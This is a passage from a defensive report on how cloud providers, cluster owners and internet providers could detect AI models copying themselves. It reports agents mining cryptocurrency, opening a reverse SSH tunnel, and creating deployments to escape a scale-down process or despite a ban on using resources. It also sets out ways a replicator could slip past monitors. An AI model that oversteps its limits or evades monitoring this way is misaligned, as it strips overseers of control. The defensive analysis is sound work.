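| Move to another provider | Very rare | Perhaps the largest transfer the account has ever made, to an unfamiliar address |

A developer can't rely only on a cap on outbound traffic, because it has to lift the cap to release a model. Sending a 1-terabyte model to 20 data centres means 20 terabytes of traffic, which would take 2,000 days under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. While the cap is lifted, an unregistered copy could easily go unnoticed among the 20 legitimate ones.

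Advance registration would work like this:

1. An engineer enters the hash of the file, the source, the destinations, the total size and a time window.
2. A second person approves the entry from a different account. Otherwise an agent that had stolen one engineer's login could register its own theft.
3. The system that sends the file checks its hash against the entry, then opens the connection to the listed destinations for that window only.
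4. The monitor subtracts the registered transfer from the day's total and applies the normal limit to the rest.
5. The connection closes when the window ends, and the monitor compares the data sent to each destination with the registered size.

The destination matters as much as the hash, because an unauthorised copy of the weights would have the same hash as the original and so would match the ledger. Its destination, a twenty-first address, would not match the entry.

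Registering transfers should remove nearly all false alarms from backups, releases and planned moves in a developer's cluster. The rest will come mainly from transfers that engineers forget to register or make in an emergency. If a developer makes ten large transfers a week and engineers fail to register 2% of them, there will be about ten false alarms a year. For each alarm, staff should first ask whether anybody on the team started the transfer and confirm the answer with a named person, since OpenAI's responders traced an alarm to a test they knew about and let the agents continue.

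Registration would remove far fewer false alarms at a public cloud provider. Suppose customers make 100,000 large transfers a day and register half of them, which seems optimistic. A provider that flagged every unregistered transfer would still get 50,000 alarms a day. Many customers would find the registration form a nuisance or an intrusion, and a person who launched a replicator from a rented account could also fill it in.

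A provider can register some transfers automatically. Its backup service and its tool for copying data between regions already record which account started a job, where the data went and whether the job follows a schedule. If the copy stays in the same customer's account, the provider can exclude it from the alarms without asking anyone. An agent that had taken over the account could also use these tools, but the copy would remain where the customer and the provider can find and delete it. Transfers to another customer or company would still need a closer look, and file size alone would rarely show whether they were harmless.

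## Detecting unusual acquisition and use of computing power

A copied model needs a machine to run on, and getting one often leaves clearer records than moving a file. Companies that rent out machines already keep these records to bill customers, plan capacity and find broken hardware. Besides the account, payment and traffic records already described, *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists customers' login addresses and devices, the energy their machines use and, at some providers, how busy each GPU's cores and memory are.

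Apart from breaking into servers, a replicator has three ways to get machines. It can open its own account and pay with money it has earned or stolen, use someone else's account, or start copies inside a cluster where it already has permission to run programs.

| Record | Its own rented account | A stolen account | A cluster it may already use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | A new email address, phone number and device | Nothing new | Nothing |
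| Payment | A new card or prepaid balance | A sudden rise in the owner's bill | Perhaps a higher bill for the cluster's owner |
| Identity check | A forged, stolen or borrowed document | The owner passed it long ago | None |
| Quota request | Possibly on the first day | Only if the owner's quota is too small | Only if the cluster sets limits |
| GPU load | From nothing to steady use within hours | New machines beside familiar ones | More work on machines already running |
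| Network destinations | A model library, then other servers | Addresses the owner has never contacted | Mostly internal |

Providers commonly cap the number of GPUs that a new account can rent. A request to raise the cap is a convenient point for a check because the customer already expects to wait for an answer. But the smallest model that copied itself in the Palisade experiments ran on a single GPU, so a replicator of that size might never need to make such a request.

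The owner of a stolen account is best placed to detect its misuse, because they can find out whether anyone at the company started the new machines. The provider should therefore report new GPU machines immediately, since a monthly bill would arrive far too late. The report should go to a contact that no one can change using the account's everyday login.

### Whether a model can get through sign-up

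The AI Security Institute tested seven models on RepliBench in 2025 and found them good at renting machines, including navigating cloud providers' websites and choosing a server of the right size. One task was to open an Amazon Web Services account and pass simulated email and text-message checks. Given ten attempts, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. Ten attempts is a reasonable allowance for a replicator, because it loses little when a sign-up fails. However, repeated failures help the provider detect it if they come from the same device or card.

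Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card that would fool a simple verification system. Models often tried to draw the card with a basic graphics program, and the results looked nothing like a real document. The institute expected later models to do much better because image generators had improved since the test.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer figures for 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. Models were still best at getting money and computing power, and weaker at installing themselves on a machine and keeping access to it. The 60% figure combines several abilities, so it does not measure how often a model now passes the identity check.

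Those results are more than a year old, and models have since partly overcome the weakness at installation, with Claude Opus 4.6 producing working copies in most of its Palisade runs. Current models may also be able to forge an identity card. However, the institute simulated outside services where it could, which probably made sign-up too easy, because a real provider can compare a new card, device or address with those of customers it has already banned. Some models also noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, which would make them look less able than they are.

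### Identity checks and the law

The United States has proposed a general identity check for cloud customers but does not seem to have finalised it. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule that would require American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers who open or keep an account. *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* (2024), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, traces the draft to two executive orders, from January 2021 and October 2023. President Trump revoked the second in January 2025. A database copy of the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, collected in March 2025, lists the rule as proposed.

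A newer rule does bind companies, but it has a different purpose. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around chip export controls by renting chips abroad.

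The threshold is far above anything a single replicator would need. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed used in export rules. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, counts for roughly 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s. The rule gives providers a reason to find out who owns their largest customers, but not to check somebody who rents one GPU for a weekend.

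A provider may check identities even when the law doesn't require it, and this seems worth doing for anyone who rents a GPU. A check makes it harder for an agent to open accounts without human help. It also makes separate accounts easier to connect, since an agent with one convincing forged ID has reason to reuse it. If a monitor later flags an account, the provider has someone to contact.

But a check at sign-up does not prevent someone from using a stolen account or launching a replicator under their own name. The draft US rule would also have covered only foreign customers of American providers, so an agent could have tried to avoid it by finding a provider elsewhere or falsely claiming to be American.

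### The firewall alarm during ROME's training

The best evidence that infrastructure records can expose an agent misusing computing power comes from the training of ROME, a model built to carry out programming and other long tasks with tools. *Let It Flow* (2025), its developers' paper, describes a training method in which the model attempted many tasks in sandboxes, or closed-off test environments, and learned from the results. The model could run code to do the tasks.

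The team held an urgent meeting after Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network, and traffic that looked like cryptomining, which is using computers to earn cryptocurrency. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured limit on outgoing traffic or a break-in from outside.

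That explanation became less convincing when the violations recurred across several training runs with no clear pattern in time. The researchers then compared the times of the firewall's alarms with their system records and the logs of the model's training episodes. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. They found in the logs of those episodes that the agent itself had started the steps that led to the traffic.

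No task had called for the agent's actions. It had used some of the team's GPUs for mining, which took them away from training and raised costs. It had also set up a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address, which the team considered the most striking case. SSH is the standard way to log in to a remote computer. Firewalls usually block unsolicited connections from outside, but in a reverse tunnel the inside machine opens the connection, and the outside machine can then send commands back through it.

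*Let It Flow* reports that the team training the model first learned of the problem from firewall alarms, not from the training curves, which show how well a model is learning. This is a success for infrastructure-level monitoring, but the alarms identified only the servers. The team found the cause by matching alarm times to the agent's logs, which a cloud provider would not normally have. With only the alarms, a provider would probably have reached the team's first conclusion, that somebody had broken in.

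The match depends on trustworthy logs. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in which METR found that agents had altered what their tool calls returned in about 7% of the transcripts it reviewed. A developer who wants to repeat the ROME team's method should store tool calls and their times where the agent has no write access, and should synchronise the clocks with the firewall's. With thousands of episodes running at once, a clock error of a few minutes could lead the developer to the wrong episode.

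The cause also remains somewhat uncertain. An agent that runs code from the internet can install a malicious package, which might start mining without any decision by the model. The package's traffic would coincide with the same episodes. The developers say that the agent took these steps on its own initiative, but readers cannot check this because their account doesn't reproduce the commands. The distinction hardly matters for a monitor, because the GPUs are misused either way.

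One case cannot show how reliable such a firewall is. The developers do not say how many alarms there were, how many had harmless causes or how much the agent did without triggering one. There is also a selection effect, since a training team whose firewall raised no alarms would have nothing to publish. The agent also did not copy itself. The tunnel could have carried model weights out, but the paper reports only mining, probing and the tunnel itself.

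### Why a miner is easier to recognise than a language model

Illicit cryptomining is the closest thing to replication that cloud security teams deal with regularly. An intruder takes over an account or a server, starts machines at the owner's expense and tries to keep them running unnoticed. Mining also leaves unusually plain traces:

- The processor repeats one kind of calculation, so its load stays high and nearly constant day and night.
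- The machine keeps a connection open to a mining pool, a server that divides the work among many miners and shares out the earnings. Security companies keep lists of known pools.
- The messages to the pool are small and regular, and they usually follow one of a few public formats.
- Most miners run well-known programs, which a signature can match.

A careful miner can hide some of this by encrypting the messages, sending them through a private relay or using only part of the processor. But renting a GPU generally costs more than the coins it can mine are worth, so few customers who pay their own bills have a reason to mine. A confirmed mining alarm is therefore strong evidence that the account is stolen, or at least that the person using it doesn't intend to pay.

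Mining detectors also benefit from how common mining is. If one observation in 10,000 came from illicit mining (an invented figure), a monitor with the same error rates as the one that had 0.25% precision for replication would have about 90% precision. A vendor's accuracy figures for mining therefore cannot be assumed to hold for replication. Security staff can also use the frequent real cases of mining to correct the detector, but nobody has a stock of real replication cases to learn from.

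Running a language model has none of these distinguishing marks. It is one of the main reasons customers rent data-centre GPUs, and its load rises and falls with the number of requests. It also has no equivalent of the mining pool. A model with its own weights can run without contacting any particular address, so a list of suspicious destinations would have few entries.

Patterns of GPU and network use might still help a provider distinguish a replicator from a public chatbot. A public chatbot receives connections from many addresses, and its load usually follows its users' waking hours. A replicator's model may serve only the harness on the same machine, which sends it one request after another. Producing text for a single user keeps a GPU's memory busy but leaves most of its arithmetic units idle. The provider would then see a machine that, at all hours, has full GPU memory, does little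 arithmetic, and has few incoming connections and many outgoing ones.

A programmer who leaves a coding agent running overnight produces the same readings, as does a small company testing a private assistant, and both are now common. The pattern also disappears if the replicator runs many tasks in parallel or answers requests from copies on other machines, as the Toronto worm's GPU servers did. Still, a provider that already records these readings could easily count how many ordinary accounts fit the pattern on a normal day, to see whether the pattern is worth adding to other evidence, such as an unfamiliar login.

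### Copies made with ordinary permissions

The hardest case for a monitor is an agent that copies itself with commands it is allowed to use. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this case on Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across a cluster of machines. An operator specifies in a "deployment" how many copies of a program to run, and Kubernetes starts or stops copies to match. Many companies let software adjust this number automatically as demand changes.

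The researchers had 21 models each act as a service on such a cluster, with ten trials per model in each of two settings. In the first setting, the agent had to keep its own workload within a healthy range. The instructions did not mention copying, but the obvious remedy for an overload was a standard command that starts more copies of the service. The task required three copies in all, and the researchers counted any beyond that as overuse.

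Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct both started new copies in all ten trials. Claude started 20 in total and never exceeded the requirement, while Qwen started 66 and exceeded it every time. A cautious engineer might also run a fourth or fifth copy as a reserve, so overuse is not necessarily sinister. Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the agents showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure, which seems a strong description of ten trials in which starting copies was the correct response.

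In a more worrying variant of the first setting, Zhang and colleagues told four of the models that they were not permitted to consume any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini did so in two trials out of ten, down from nine. Qwen3-32b, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, still copied itself in nine. The results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still copying itself in all ten trials, which conflicts with the researchers' statement that the Claude models complied perfectly. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, o4-mini copied itself in three trials instead of two. They take this as evidence that survival pressure brings the risk back, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance.

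In the second setting, the agent had to keep its service available while an automated process kept reducing the number of copies to free up resources. If the agent added copies to the same deployment, the process removed them again. A trial counted as a success if the agent created a separate deployment, which the process did not control. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven trials out of ten and Claude Sonnet 4 in four, while most models never did.

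*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the same laboratory, describes the second setting again. Its results are the same as the earlier ones, except that two Qwen3-32b rows are swapped, so it does not count as a second experiment. It includes tests of newer models for other risks but not for this one.

It usefully adds a set of command logs. In one, the agent reads the operations manual, looks up which deployment it belongs to and raises the number of copies to 11. It then finds the software image (the packaged program) it runs from and starts it in a new deployment called "replica-close-backup". The escape takes one command, and an engineer might well have chosen the same name. In another log, Claude 3.7 Sonnet creates a new deployment but then checks the old one, which is still shrinking, and creates a second one that nobody needs.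 Either behaviour could fill a cluster, but the second looks more like confusion than an intent to spread.

Whether these agents replicated autonomously depends on what the humans had approved. An operator who gives an agent the scaling command and tells it to deal with overloads has arguably approved some copies in advance. An agent that continues after the operator has forbidden it to use resources has no such approval. The second setting falls in between, because the agent was instructed to take "appropriate measures" but somebody had also set up the process that was shutting the copies down. The closed-weight models in the tests ran through an API, so their copies contained no weights and needed no GPU. This made them the lightest kind of replicator, although Zhang and colleagues' definition of self-replication includes copying the weights.

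A cloud provider would probably notice nothing. The new copies ran on machines that the customer had already rented, and they did the work those machines normally did. The cluster's owner is in a much better position, because Kubernetes can log every command along with the account that issued it. Three rules of permitted behaviour would cover most of what these agents did:

1. Set a maximum number of copies for each service, so that overuse hits a limit.
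2. Let the automatic scaling software, and not the agent, change the number of copies. The agent can report an overload without having permission to fix it.
3. Raise an alarm when a service's own account creates a new deployment, above all one that runs the service's own image.

The last rule should cause few false alarms, because engineers and release tools normally create deployments from their own accounts. But it can miss an agent that holds an engineer's login, as many coding agents do. The log then shows the engineer starting a backup service, and someone has to ask the engineer whether they did.

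### Adding up work split between accounts

A replicator could also spread its GPUs across many small accounts so that no single customer looks unusual. Developers training large models could evade regulation in a similar way. Some proposed and enacted rules apply only above a total amount of computation, such as 10²⁶ operations, so a developer might split a training run into smaller jobs that each stay below the threshold. Seferis and Fist call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting a bank transfer to avoid a reporting limit, and conclude that detecting it is probably feasible.

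They consider three methods. The developer could run the parts one after another, run them side by side in several accounts, or disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation. The proposed detection works in two stages:

1. Compare each job with three thresholds: total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between its machines. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above only some of them counts as potentially training. For total operations they suggest a threshold of about 10²⁴, a hundredth of the legal limit, to leave room for splitting.
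2. For each customer, add up the suspicious jobs that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum exceeds the legal limit, or the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model in a few years, inspect the customer.

The argument is strongest on disguise. A developer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training requires, so disguising a job that exceeds the thresholds will not bring it below them. Seferis and Fist identify one way to evade detection, a future training method whose parts hardly need to exchange data.

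They support the method by reasoning and did not test it on any provider's records, so its detection and false alarm rates have not been measured. They are willing to accept false alarms because they expect only a few companies to be able to afford training on this scale, which would keep the number of inspections small.

The conclusion rests on five assumptions, and they fit replication much less well than training:

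| Assumption | For training a frontier model | For running copies of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten providers can host the work | Plausible, because of the cost | False, since one GPU can be enough |
| Providers record the main measurements of each job | Mostly true already | Also true, but the measurements look ordinary |
| Providers know who their customers are | Seferis and Fist say they already must, though the general US rule is only a proposal | Fails if the account is stolen |
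| Providers share information about large jobs | Only partly in place | Even small jobs would have to be included |
| The developer wants to finish within about 18 months | Likely | A replicator has no deadline |

A single copy of a model would fall far below the threshold of 10²⁴ operations. Producing one token takes about two operations for each parameter, so a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 54 billion operations per token. At 50 tokens per second, it would perform about 8.5 × 10¹⁹ operations in a year. Nearly 12,000 such copies would have to run for a year to reach the threshold. Lowering the threshold enough to catch a single copy would flag almost every customer who uses a GPU.

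The point about disguise partly carries over. A replicator with its own weights can add fake traffic, but it still has to keep the model in memory. That takes 54 gigabytes for the 27-billion-parameter model. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size reduces this to about 14 gigabytes, with some loss of quality. A provider can therefore rule out machines with too little memory, but most of the GPUs that people rent for AI have enough.

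Counting a customer's accounts across providers may be more useful than counting the computing operations they run. If providers such as the three in the Palisade chain compared scrambled versions of card numbers, identity documents and device identifiers, they could find a customer who had opened small GPU accounts at several of them within a day. Some honest customers also do this when they shop around, and privacy law would restrict the exchange. Nor would it connect accounts that a replicator had stolen from different owners, or machines that no cloud provider runs.

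## Detecting replication outside large data centres

A replicator could avoid cloud providers by spreading through TV boxes, routers and other connected devices in homes. Until recently, such devices seemed too weak to run a useful model. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, Anthropic, 2026) tests whether that is still true.

### Anthropic's tests on household devices

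In one test, researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each. No single box has enough memory for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each box ran two of the model's layers (the successive stages of its calculation) and passed the result to the next box over a local network. The model worked but wrote only 0.39 tokens per second, so a 500-token script would take about 21 minutes. According to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, the researchers split and installed the model themselves, so the test shows that cheap hardware can run such a model, but not that an AI could take over the hardware.

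In a second test, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to install another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware, including a hobbyist's circuit board and a PC with a gaming GPU. It got Llama running on eight of them. The first generation of agents succeeded in 45% of attempts. When each agent left notes about its errors for the next, later generations succeeded in 61% to 84%. A replicator that keeps such notes would probably leave fewer failed attempts for a monitor to find.

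The third test covered the whole process. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and planted a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, break in, copy the model to them and start it. It could get in through the Android Debug Bridge, which lets developers install and run software remotely and which the researchers had left open with no login required. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Smaller models completed individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

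Nobody has yet combined these pieces. In the third test, GLM-5.2 directed the spread but again installed Llama 3.1 8B. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, Llama takes up about 4 gigabytes, which is all the memory one of the TV boxes has. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They also call the results an upper bound because of the missing login.

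In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the operating system Rocky Linux, complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" because the researchers' own software launched the agents, instructed them to spread and gave them open targets. This is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of an imminent outbreak, but the open debug channel is realistic. In 2018, a cryptomining worm called ADB.Miner spread through the same channel on real Android devices, including TV boxes.

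The rest of the study's warning is a forecast. Zhou and Freeman estimate that household replicators would double in number every few days. If models of 30 billion parameters or fewer keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights to become possible "soon after". As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of a small model completing the whole process.

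Models that fit on one very cheap device are still unreliable. Saxton ran a 1-billion-parameter model on a small home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave the model a list of three devices it could control. The model issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### What remains visible in a home

Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* expected replication to stand out on a monitored company network, because copying a large model means moving hundreds of gigabytes. A small model of four gigabytes spreading between homes wouldn't stand out in this way, because it is about as much data as an hour or two of high-definition video, which a TV box is built to receive.

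量子位 reports that network operators could easily spot a TV box that keeps moving several gigabytes. This is more convincing for uploads than for downloads, since a TV box rarely needs to send that much data. But a household's devices usually share one public address through the home router, so the internet provider may not know whether an upload came from a TV box or from someone backing up photos. A copy that downloads its weights also avoids the upload.

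A model split across many boxes leaves a different trace, because each box has to send the next one several kilobytes for every token. At the speed Anthropic measured, that is one small message about every two and a half seconds while the model is writing. Few homes contain 15 suitable boxes, so a replicator would have to connect boxes in different homes over the internet. Games, video calls and file sharing also connect homes directly, but it would be odd for two TV boxes to exchange small messages day and night for weeks. An internet provider could look for this pattern, though nobody seems to have measured how many innocent households would match it.

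Power use and heat are almost useless for detecting replication on home devices. A box that draws 5 extra watts while running a model uses an extra 0.12 kilowatt-hours a day, about as much as boiling a kettle once. The householder is more likely to notice films stuttering, and will probably assume the box is faulty.

| Trace | Who could record it | Whether anyone is responsible for looking |
|---|---|---|
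| Scanning of addresses across the internet | Internet providers, and researchers who monitor unused addresses | Researchers look routinely, but cannot clean the devices |
| Scanning and copying inside one home | The home router | Almost nobody reads its records |
| A download of a few gigabytes | The internet provider and the site that supplies the file | Nobody, because it looks like normal use |
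| An upload of a few gigabytes | The internet provider | Some providers watch heavy use, mainly to manage capacity |
| Constant small messages between homes | The internet providers at both ends | Nobody by default |
| Extra power and heat | The householder | Nobody |

The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit, comes closest to doing this monitoring. It scans the internet every day for exposed and infected devices, including those with an open debug channel, and sends free reports to network operators and national response teams. The owner of a TV box, for example, gets the warning only if their internet provider passes it on.

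### Worms and botnets that people noticed but did not stop

Researchers have detected internet-wide outbreaks for more than twenty years with network telescopes, which are blocks of internet addresses that no machine uses. Apart from mistakes, surveys and stray replies to forged traffic, anything sent to these addresses comes from scanners. The University of California, San Diego ran a telescope that covered about 1 in 256 addresses in IPv4, the older and still common addressing system, so a worm that picked its targets at random would hit it about once in every 256 attempts.

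The Slammer worm of January 2003 was hard to miss. It fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and each infected machine sent out copies as fast as its connection allowed. In the first minute, the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Within ten minutes, Slammer had reached most of the roughly 75,000 machines it could infect, even though Microsoft had published a fix for the weakness it exploited six months earlier. Network telescopes recorded the worm clearly, and people whose networks collapsed under the traffic noticed it too. Operators got the traffic under control by blocking the one port Slammer used, but by then it had nearly run out of machines to infect.

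Mirai spread more slowly in 2016, but people still failed to contain it. It was a botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled by an operator, and it spread by trying about 60 factory-set logins on cameras, video recorders and routers. At first it doubled in size about every 75 minutes. Researchers monitoring unused internet addresses could recognise its scanning packets by a number in them, which let them count infected devices with very few false alarms. Mirai nonetheless grew to about 600,000 devices, and that October its attack on the company Dyn made many well-known websites unreachable. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but a device that kept its old password could be reinfected within minutes. The police caught Mirai's creators, but one of them had already published the code, and others built new versions from it.

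Botnets of Android TV boxes are the closest precedent for Anthropic's scenario. In December 2024, Germany's cybersecurity agency ordered the larger internet providers to redirect traffic from about 30,000 devices infected with BadBox, malware that came pre-installed on some of them. This cut the devices off from the botnet's operators but did not remove the malware. In July 2025, Google sued the people behind a successor, BadBox 2.0, which by Google's count had infected more than 10 million devices.

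Another botnet, Kimwolf, had more than 2 million devices at its peak. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has since found a seventh version, with control servers that are harder to disable and attack traffic that imitates web browsers.

Zhou and Freeman calculate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model, each using 15 boxes. 量子位 reports a combined speed of 80,000 tokens per second, equal to about 40 H100 GPUs, but 133,000 copies at the measured 0.39 tokens per second each would produce only about 52,000. Either speed is modest compared with that of a commercial data centre, so the main difficulty with such a replicator would be removing it.

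The methods that worked against earlier outbreaks would work less well here. Blocking one port contained Slammer's traffic because Slammer had only one way in, whereas an AI replicator could try others. The German agency could redirect BadBox's traffic because the devices depended on their operators' servers, but a replicator with its own weights has no such servers. The effect of seizing servers doesn't always last, either. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that agencies from eight countries seized the Emotet malware's servers in 2021 and that it was spreading again within a year.

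The remaining option is to make each infected device infect, on average, fewer than one other before somebody cleans it. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, each one infects about 0.23 others a day. Cleaning alone would stop the growth only if the average device stayed infected for less than about 4.3 days, which seems unlikely for a TV box that gets no security updates. Closing debug channels and banning weak factory passwords, as Britain has done, would allow more time for cleaning because each infected device would have fewer others to infect. Anthropic recommends such hardening but, according to ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), also wants people to prepare for a world where these replicators "are here to stay".

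### Agents that copy only their text files

*Personality Self-Replicators* is mainly about the lightest kind of replicator, which does not copy model weights. Its example is OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running AI agents. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest. In the essay's harmless illustration, a user called Alice tells her agent to copy itself. While she sleeps, the agent uses her login to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its text files and starts the new agent.

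The worry is that agents could keep replicating without supervision, using free hosting or paying with a saved credit card or the proceeds of scams. The essay compares the likely harm to that of computer viruses and considers it much less severe than the harm from models that copy their own weights. It credits the AI Security Institute's RepliBench with describing the same case earlier, under the label "API only".

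According to the essay, such an agent is hard even to notice because it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. The essay recommends that hosting companies plan how to find servers that frequently call model providers and then check those servers for dangerous behaviour, but the first step would flag an enormous number of ordinary programs. Its advice that model providers learn to recognise these agents seems more promising, because a provider has the account and payment records and its systems process the text of every request.

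The text an agent sends to its model provider may be the best evidence of replication. A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness normally resends the agent's files each time (50 kilobytes is roughly 12,500 tokens). The provider could look for unrelated accounts whose requests begin with the same text. Matching instructions would prove little, since thousands of people start from the same template, but matching private notes would have few innocent explanations unless one person had opened both accounts. An agent could evade this check by rewording its notes for each copy, and some customers' contracts forbid the provider to keep their requests. If a copy runs on an existing customer's account, the provider could more simply tell the customer that a new server has started using it.

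The essay's readers raised several objections:

- **Expense and passivity.** One reader who ran an OpenClaw agent thought that effective agents needed expensive frontier models, and found that the agent kept asking for permission. The same reader expected the risk to become serious in six to nine months, once open-weight models caught up. That time has now more or less passed, and GLM-5.2's results suggest that the forecast was about right on ability, though they say little about inclination.
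- **Bot checks.** Another reader doubted that agents could get past the tests that websites use to keep out bots, and expected their failed attempts to give defenders an early warning. This is a good argument about new accounts, but not about stolen ones.
- **A trail of spending.** A third argued that the agents' appetite for model calls would both limit and expose them, and that cryptocurrency payments are traceable. The essay's author replied that providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day and that successful agents would blend in. The arithmetic supports the reply, since an agent that used 5 million tokens a day would account for one in 2 million of a provider's tokens if the provider handled 10 trillion.

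Two other comments bear on monitor design. One reader expected these agents to make many copies with small budgets instead of a few with large ones. An agent with enough money for 500 million tokens could fund 100 copies with 5 million each, and would lose little if a few failed. An alarm on heavy use by one account would then miss all 100, so the provider would do better to compare accounts with each other. Another reader, who runs an identity service for agents that use cryptocurrency, reported that suspicious agents overwhelmingly had payment addresses with almost no history. An account's age is easy to check and hard to fake, though stolen accounts can be old.

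One comment compared partial suppression to antibiotic resistance. If providers shut down most of the agents but not all, it argued, the survivors will be the ones that are hardest to detect, and they will pass on whatever protected them. This could happen, because the agents can edit the files they copy. But taken literally, the argument would also rule out most action against ordinary malware. A more reasonable conclusion is that a provider that finds one agent should search for related copies before closing the account, as long as the search takes hours and not weeks.

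All of this evidence disappears if the agents switch to an open-weight model on hijacked machines, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues did.

### Whether slow spread protects a replicator

A household replicator would be slow even if it made no effort to hide. If taking over one device required 300 requests to the model, with answers of 200 tokens each, the model on the 15 TV boxes would need about 43 hours just to generate the answers. Slow activity is harder to notice on any given day, but it also gives defenders more time. Ten doublings turn one infected device into about 1,000, which takes 85 seconds at Slammer's early rate, 12.5 hours at Mirai's and 30 days for a replicator that doubles every three days.

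Slowing down also doesn't reduce the evidence that each new copy leaves. If one address in 10,000 has an open debug channel, a replicator that scans at random needs about 10,000 attempts to find each new device. Over three days that is one attempt every 26 seconds, which few monitors would flag. But a network telescope covering 1 in 256 addresses would still receive about 39 of those attempts, the same number as if the scan had taken a minute. Those attempts might be hard to distinguish from the scans of existing botnets. A replicator that found its targets inside the home network or on a public list of exposed devices would never contact the telescope.

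A short calculation shows when slowness helps. Let *p* be the chance per day that somebody notices a given infected device, and let *T* be the doubling time in days. If growth is steady, defenders can expect their first alarm when the number of infected devices reaches about

1 + 0.69 / (*p* × *T*)

Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance per day of detecting each device that runs a copy of the AI, and the number of these devices doubles every three days. The first detection would come, on average, when there are 24 devices, after about two weeks. Defenders would then have another 16 days before there are 1,000. The same monitor would be useless against a worm as fast as Slammer, because the first detection would be expected only at about 700,000 machines, far more than Slammer could infect.

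If the replicator slows to one doubling every six days, the result depends on how much harder it becomes to notice:

| Doubling time | Chance of noticing each device per day | Infected devices at the first expected alarm | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1% | 24 | 14 days |
| 6 days | 1% | 13 | 22 days |
| 6 days | 0.5% | 24 | 28 days |
| 6 days | 0.1% | 117 | 41 days |

Halving the speed therefore helps the replicator reach more devices undetected only if it cuts the daily chance of detection by more than half. This could easily happen with a monitor that has a fixed daily limit, because activity just below the limit never raises an alarm. It is less likely with a monitor that adds up evidence over several weeks, but such a monitor needs records that go back that far. An internet provider that deletes its traffic records after two days could not link a household replicator's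 transfers, which might be three days apart. Keeping every customer's connection records for a month would solve this, but privacy law may not allow it.

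## Testing a monitor against replicators that avoid detection

A replicator that slows its transfers to stay under a monitor's daily limit is practising evasion, which means changing its behaviour so that a detector labels it harmless. Evasion makes any detection rate measured on replicators that did not try to hide unreliable for those that do. Similarly, a speed camera might catch 95% of speeding drivers in its first week, when nobody knows where it is, but that rate no longer applies a month later, when local drivers have learned to brake just before they reach it.

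Guan and colleagues deliberately left concealment out of their worm, so catching every copy of it would be a fairly easy test for a monitor. Nobody seems to have published a test of an infrastructure monitor against a replicator that hides. The closest evidence comes from intrusion and malware detectors.

### Harmful activity that resembles normal activity

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested a descendant of Forrest and colleagues' system-call detector. The detector learned normal behaviour from two days of file downloads and then caught a ready-made attack on the file server. Wagner and Soto then produced a variant of the attack that had a similarly harmful effect but caused no mismatches with the record of normal behaviour, so no threshold, however strict, would have caught it. Once they had written the search software, they found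 the variant in a few hours.

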